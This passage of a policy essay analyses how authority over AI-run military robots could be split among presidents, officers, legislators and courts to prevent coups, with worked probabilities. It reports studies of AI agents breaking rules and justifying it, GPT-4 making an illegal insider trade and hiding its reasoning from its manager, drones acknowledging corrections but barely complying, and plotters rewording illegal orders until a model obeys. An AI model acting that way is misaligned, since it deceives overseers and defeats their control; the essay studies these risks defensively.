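A failed coup would give him a better opportunity. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* uses data on military purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. It argues that a coup, whether it succeeds or fails, temporarily makes it harder for the remaining elite to coordinate against the dictator. A president who had just survived a coup attempt could re-key the whole force as an emergency security measure, and officers who objected would look like sympathisers of the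 plotters.

The safest time for a ruler to act may be before the robots arrive. The rules about whose credentials the software accepts could then look like a technical detail in a contract, and no general would yet have a key to lose. Officers who wanted to keep a share of control would have to contest those rules before the machines seemed important.

The danger of a pre-emptive coup also depends on what the general's credential can do. If it can start the brigade by itself, a 40% chance of success may be plausible. If it can only keep the brigade in its depot, her chance might be nearer 5%, and with the other values unchanged, she would do better to give up the credential than to rebel.

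## Can control be arranged so that officers can block but not seize?

The danger a general poses depends partly on which approvals the software requires before the robots move. Under threshold authorisation, any *k* of the *n* key-holders can approve an action together, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it, because their refusal leaves only *k* − 1 to approve. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other.

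Suppose seven generals hold keys, and each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Generals needed to act | Generals needed to block | Chance that enough are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 97.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 85.0% |
| 7 | 1 | 47.8% |

Within a single group of key-holders, requiring more approvals makes a seizure harder but a veto easier. If all seven generals must approve an order, instead of five, plotters among them have to recruit everyone. But any one general can then block a lawful order, or demand something in return for approving it. In more than half of all emergencies, at least one general will be out of reach and the robots can't be deployed. Requiring only four approvals largely solves both problems, but then four generals could take the capital.

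### Separate keys for the president and the officers

The trade-off is less severe if the key-holders are not interchangeable. Suppose an order needs the president's command and the approval of three of five officers. The president can block it alone, and the officers can block it if three of them refuse. On paper, the officers have negative control but no positive control, because even all five together can't move a robot without the president.

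If each person were reachable 90% of the time, this system could approve an order 89.2% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from requiring the president, since at least three of the five officers would be reachable 99.1% of the time. If the vice president could give the command when the president was unreachable, the figure would rise to 98.2%. But plotters would then need only the president or the vice president, and in the 1991 Moscow coup attempt the vice president sided with the plotters.

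The system also fails if the president and three officers collude. If each officer would comply with an illegal order with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the president has a 5.8% chance of finding three among the five. If he can replace everyone who refuses and ask the replacements, his chance rises to 25%, and a second round of replacements raises it to 48%. If the law let him replace only one of the five officers during the crisis, his chance would be only 9.9%. His real chances are probably higher than these figures, because officers influence one another and a president picks replacements who seem pliable.

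Deadlock is the opposite problem, because any three officers can also veto a lawful order. The designers could make an order valid if the president gives it and either three of the five officers or the leaders of both legislative chambers approve it. The officers could then stop a president who acted alone, but not one who had the support of those leaders.

In the opening illustration, if an armed crowd marched on the legislature, legislative leaders would probably approve the president's order within minutes. If the president wanted to shut the legislature out, they would refuse, and the officers' veto would hold. The officers would also find it hard to get a larger budget in exchange for their cooperation, because the president could seek the legislators' approval instead.

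The second route also has weaknesses. Plotters could seize two politicians and force them to use their keys. An executive coup often works through a compliant legislature, and a president whose party controlled both chambers could ignore the officers entirely. Whether this last possibility is a flaw depends partly on how much one trusts generals to judge a government that still has a legislative majority.

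### Speed, war and a key for use at home

Requiring approval from several officers doesn't have to be slow. Suppose each officer takes ten minutes on average to answer, and the waiting times vary at random (following an exponential distribution). If three of five officers must answer, the third answer arrives after 7.8 minutes on average. This is faster than waiting for one particular officer, because the slowest two answers aren't needed. If all seven officers in a group of seven must answer, the average wait is about 26 minutes.

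Even 7.8 minutes is too long for air defences when missiles are approaching, so a military will want some machines to operate under standing orders. It could apply the strict rule only where a coup is the main worry. A commander might then have sole authority over air defences and robots fighting abroad, while any robot entering the capital would need the mixed approval. The military could still defend the borders if an enemy killed the president. The president's key for using robots at home could pass to civilian successors and never to the officers, so a general would gain no power at home by cutting off the president's telephone.

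Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter version, which would ban AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Fully autonomous weapons could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders or other AI systems, but only human soldiers could deal with a domestic insurrection. Rulers would still depend on many people to suppress an insurrection, the task where that dependence has restrained them most. The state would also have to keep paying for a substantial human army after robots had become better at fighting, and finance ministers might not defend that expense for long.

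Any line between home and abroad depends on definitions. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer considers autonomous drones that attack anything meeting President Trump's test for an "invasion" of the United States, which would presumably include migrants crossing the southern border to seek asylum. The lawyer thinks this would arguably be legal. A president could invoke the Insurrection Act to escape the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally keeps soldiers out of law enforcement. He could then cite the 1827 Supreme Court case *Martin v. Mott* to claim that no court may review his finding that an insurrection exists.

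A rule based on location is harder to dispute than one based on who the enemy is. The software could require the domestic key for any robot within 50 kilometres of the capital, whatever the president called the people there. If a foreign army really did arrive, the officers and legislators would have good reason to approve the robots' use. Plotters might still send the robots false position signals, so the robots would need more than one way to determine their location.

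### Splitting up the force

Forethought's broader principle is that no single person should control enough autonomous force to stage a coup. Militaries could follow it by keeping the ordinary hierarchy and putting many junior officers in charge of small groups of robots. A general could then use a large force only through human subordinates.

Suppose an army has 10,000 robots and a coup needs 500. If 200 officers command 50 robots each, a general has to recruit ten of them. If each officer she approaches has a 10% chance of reporting her, she has only a 35% chance of approaching ten without being reported. These officers could also stall or misunderstand orders, as human soldiers can.

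An army that splits its force this way gives up some of the speed and savings that made automation attractive. Its commanders will be tempted to let one network coordinate all 200 groups, and whoever runs that network may be able to bypass the officers. The groups near the capital also matter far more than the rest, so if ten friends of one general command them, the other 190 officers offer little protection.

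The alternative is to let a large force act as one body but require several people to approve its orders, with more approvals for larger changes of objective. Forethought adds that a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. If the court doesn't answer, the order must either be blocked, which lets anyone who detains the judges stop the army, or go through, which lets plotters avoid a veto by cutting the judges' telephone lines. Requiring a court to approve a cordon around a legislature in advance would be reasonable, since that can usually wait an hour. In a foreign war, a court could do little more than review orders afterwards.

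Forethought also wants a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving correctly. This would be useful if the robots had already left the depot on a plotter's orders. But if twenty people could each shut down the whole army, and each had a 1% chance of misusing the switch in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be 18%. Plotters could also use the switch to disable the robots that would have opposed them. Giving each unit its own switch, and requiring two people to operate it, would limit the damage.

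Using several suppliers guards against a different danger, a hidden instruction that makes the machines obey someone at the company that built them. Forethought points out that dividing the contracts among manufacturers isn't enough if they all use AI from the same developer, so the AI should come from several developers too. This protects the keys only against sabotage by suppliers, because a president or general with valid credentials could command machines from five companies as easily as machines from one.

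### Who can change the keys, and who guards the machines?

These rules don't constrain someone who can rewrite them. An official who controls re-keying could replace the five officers' credentials with those of five friends and satisfy every threshold. Changing the keys should need more approval than using them, for example from the president, four of the five officers and a legislative leader. This would make changes slower, but most of them can wait a day.

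The system should cancel keys faster than it issues them, because a stolen key must be cancelled immediately. Two officers might be able to cancel a suspect key at once, while a new key would start working only after three days. Someone who can cancel keys but not issue them can block the force but can't command it, provided the number of approvals required stays at three. If the software instead required a majority of the remaining keyholders, a president who cancelled three dissenters' keys would need only the two officers who agreed with him.

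The three days would also give legislators time to hear about the change. When the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon, it has 30 days to tell Congress, which would be far too slow here. The system could instead automatically notify the leaders of all the main parties before any new key became active. They would have no veto, but they could object publicly, go to court or warn the remaining officers.

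The notice could also provoke a coup by officers who learned they were about to lose their keys. This is a good reason to remove officers' positive control before introducing any other reform that threatens them.

Approval rules are less able to solve the problem of custody, because the officers who run a depot may be able to replace the computers that check credentials. Suppose a technician needs four hours to convert one robot this way. Fifty technicians working eight hours a day would take 100 days to convert 10,000 robots but only five days to convert the 500 needed for a coup. To catch them, a government would need inspectors who visited more often than every five days and reported to somebody outside the army.

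A government could also store ammunition away from the robots, under a different service, and bar key-holders from commanding depots. Each of these measures makes the robots slower to use when an enemy attacks. The government might therefore apply the strictest ones only to depots within easy reach of the capital, and accept more risk of seizure at bases near a threatened border.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

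The checks described so far all depend on people. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building one into AI agents. They want the law to require that these agents, at least in high-stakes work such as government, refuse to break a broad set of laws even when the person they serve tells them to. Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that engineers would have to translate a few laws into computer code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly.

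The case for this starts with why people obey the law. An official who violates someone's rights may go to prison or face a lawsuit. These threats don't deter an AI agent, and if its developers have trained it only to serve its boss, it will avoid crimes only when they might get the boss into trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". Like Forethought, they fear that a would-be dictator could use them to replace people who might refuse to help. Banning AI from government would also prevent this, but the government would then miss out on better public services and might fall behind foreign rivals.

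Ordinary legal remedies are also weaker against governments, which often have immunity or pay their officials' damages. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that somebody should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before a government gives them any power.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that AI systems should follow the law rather than a set of moral values because legislatures enact laws democratically, the texts come from a few recognised sources, and courts exist to settle disputes about them. Moral principles have none of these advantages, and a company that chose the principles for an army's AI would have great power over that army.

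This kind of check is attractive because, unlike an officer, a robot that can only refuse orders has no budget to protect or friends to promote, and it can refuse a general as readily as a president. It could also work after a human veto has failed. If three compliant officers released a robot brigade, the robots might still refuse to clear the parliament.

But the check lasts only as long as the model stays in place. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a state should own the rules on when military AI refuses, decide when to update or roll back a model, and be able to replace any supplier's model with another. They want to stop companies from setting limits on what a government may do, and a government has good reason to want that too. Yet a president who can replace a model that refuses his order with one that accepts it has in effect given the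 force new keys. For the check to survive, the powers they assign to "the state" would have to belong to the same group of people who must approve new keys.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that designers might be able to make AI chips that run an agent only if a public or private body has certified it as law-following, and that Congress could require the government to use only those chips. Plotters in a depot would then need uncertified chips as well as time. But the certifying body would become another gatekeeper, and an obvious target for a president who wanted a more obedient model.

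### How reliably do models follow rules?

AI models now have considerable legal knowledge. According to the workshop proceedings, OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. But a model that can explain a rule may still break it when the rule interferes with its task.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that AI agents tended to prioritize completing their task over obeying American copyright law. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined agents that bought goods for a company whose rules required certified vendors. Under certain institutional signals, the agents stopped treating the rule as binding, weighed it against the money they could save, and openly justified their violations. In an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, made an illegal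 insider trade under pressure from a manager, and then hid its reasoning from that manager.

Open violations are easier to catch because a supervisor can find them in the logs. That helps somewhat in a purchasing department, but a supervisor who reads a robot brigade's logs the next morning may be too late to stop them.

Tests in military settings are more discouraging. *WARBENCH* (2026) gave language models military scenarios and recorded how often they refused to take part. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4%. How often a model refused was unrelated to how well it followed the law when it did take part. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence in those scenarios was as severe as in the others. *WARBENCH* attributes the refusals to training priorities and simple keyword filters rather than legal reasoning.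 Companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

An AI system could score perfectly on such a test and still help with a coup. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) bases its benchmark on the laws of targeting, which apply to "attacks", meaning acts of violence against an adversary. Surrounding a parliament with robots that don't fire may not count as an attack, but it would violate constitutional law, which a test of targeting law doesn't cover.

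Researchers have begun to test directly how AI models respond to requests for help with political abuses. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests for help with authoritarian projects, twelve of which concern military coups. A real order to a brigade would probably look more routine than a request for help with a coup. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Müller and colleagues, 2025) may therefore be a better template for testing robots. It gives agents innocent-looking requests that they could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully, then checks which they do.

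A model's political behaviour may also vary with the language of the request. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far models help users who want to shift power, cites Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that eight models favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. An army that relied on such models would have to test them in every language its officers might use.

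A model that screens orders has to be extremely reliable, because almost all military orders are lawful. Suppose a model refuses 95% of unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones, and one order in 10,000 is unlawful. It will refuse about a hundred lawful orders for every unlawful one it stops. Commanders would soon demand an override, which a plotter could also use.

Plotters with a copy of the model could also rehearse, trying the same illegal order in different wordings until one worked. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of working, fifty attempts would give them a 92% chance of finding at least one that did. A human general would become suspicious long before hearing fifty versions of the same request. Every robot might also run the same model, so a wording that worked on one would probably work on them all. Rehearsing would be harder if copies of the model were closely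 guarded and every refusal went straight to people outside the chain of command, as Forethought suggests for requests to help with a coup.

### Weapons have to be predictable

A commander needs to know what her weapons will do when she gives an order, and a robot that evaluates each order is harder to predict. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how military AI agents could escape control even without legal training. They might interpret an order differently from the officer who gave it, accept a correction but carry on much as before, or stick to their own assessment when the operator's differs.

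In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to ignore it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo would measure such failures by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the change the commander intended, which gives 0.4 here. To pass certification, a system would have to score at least 0.9 on large corrections and 0.6 on moderate ones.

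A robot that rightly refused an illegal order would score zero for that order, as would a robot that an enemy had deceived. A commander watching a screen might struggle to tell the two apart, and in a battle she would probably assume the enemy had deceived the robot. This is a serious objection to letting weapons make open-ended legal judgments, even if officers who want obedient weapons can also use it as an excuse.

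Sahoo's framework requires agents to defer to an operator's explicit override unless doing so would violate hard-coded safety constraints. A narrow constraint, such as one barring robots from entering the capital without the domestic key, could work well because engineers can test it thousands of times and commanders can plan around it. A broad rule such as "obey the constitution" is much less suitable for hard-coding.

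As a compromise, the model's legal judgment could pause an order rather than cancel it. If the model classed an order as probably unlawful, the robots would stop until the order received another approval, perhaps from the legislative leaders. A mistaken pause would delay a domestic operation by minutes, and such operations can usually wait that long. Robots fighting abroad could work under narrower rules, such as a ban on firing on people who are surrendering.

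### Who tells the machine what the law is?

In a constitutional crisis, the parties disagree about what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an AI agent rely on its own reading of the law, but they worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore some ways of winning a case, such as bribing a judge or obtaining a presidential pardon, because these don't make an action legal.

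But prediction works poorly in the area that matters most for coups. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many rules that bind a president never come before a court. The former CIA lawyer explains that before an attack, perhaps nobody has suffered the kind of harm that lets a person sue, and that judges may decide war powers are a political question. The lawyer also says that very few national security practices are clearly illegal. A machine that refused only clearly illegal orders might therefore refuse very little.

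Existing criminal laws may not fit machines either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent, which lawyers can't simply apply to AI. In South Korea, guilt for insurrection depended on whether each defendant had recognised the plan's aim. A thousand robots might each block one street or guard one door without any information that would reveal the plan. The order might look unlawful only to a system that saw all the tasks together.

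A U.S. president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring AI agents to reject such an interpretation would intrude on that authority. If the agents had to accept it, they would offer no protection in Maurer's scenario, where the robots would deploy because a draft Justice Department opinion declares the president's plan lawful.

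Giving judges the last word creates a different risk. If one district judge could change how every government AI agent interpreted the law, a president would need to influence only that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to three district judges chosen at random nationwide. If 30% of judges would side with an unlawful order, a president who could choose his judge would easily find one of them, but a random panel of three would have a majority on his side only about 22% of the time.

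The judges might also try to seize power. Forethought observes that if a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive today, the army would probably ignore it, but machines trained to defer completely to the court would obey. Forethought prefers training machines to predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, though it admits that this is less well defined. Following the intentions of whoever wrote the machines' rules would be worse, because nobody else might know those intentions, and following the text alone would reward anyone who found a loophole.

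A machine that obeys whatever rules are in force could end up serving a successful coup. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. If plotters held the capital for a day and issued decrees in the proper format, such models might treat the decrees as law and anyone who resisted as a criminal.

Developers could instead train the machines to hand an order back to the human key-holders whenever a court, the legislature and the president disagree about it, so that the machines don't have to choose a side. But if the key-holders follow the two-route rule, a president could still send the machines in with the support of either three of the five officers or both legislative leaders.
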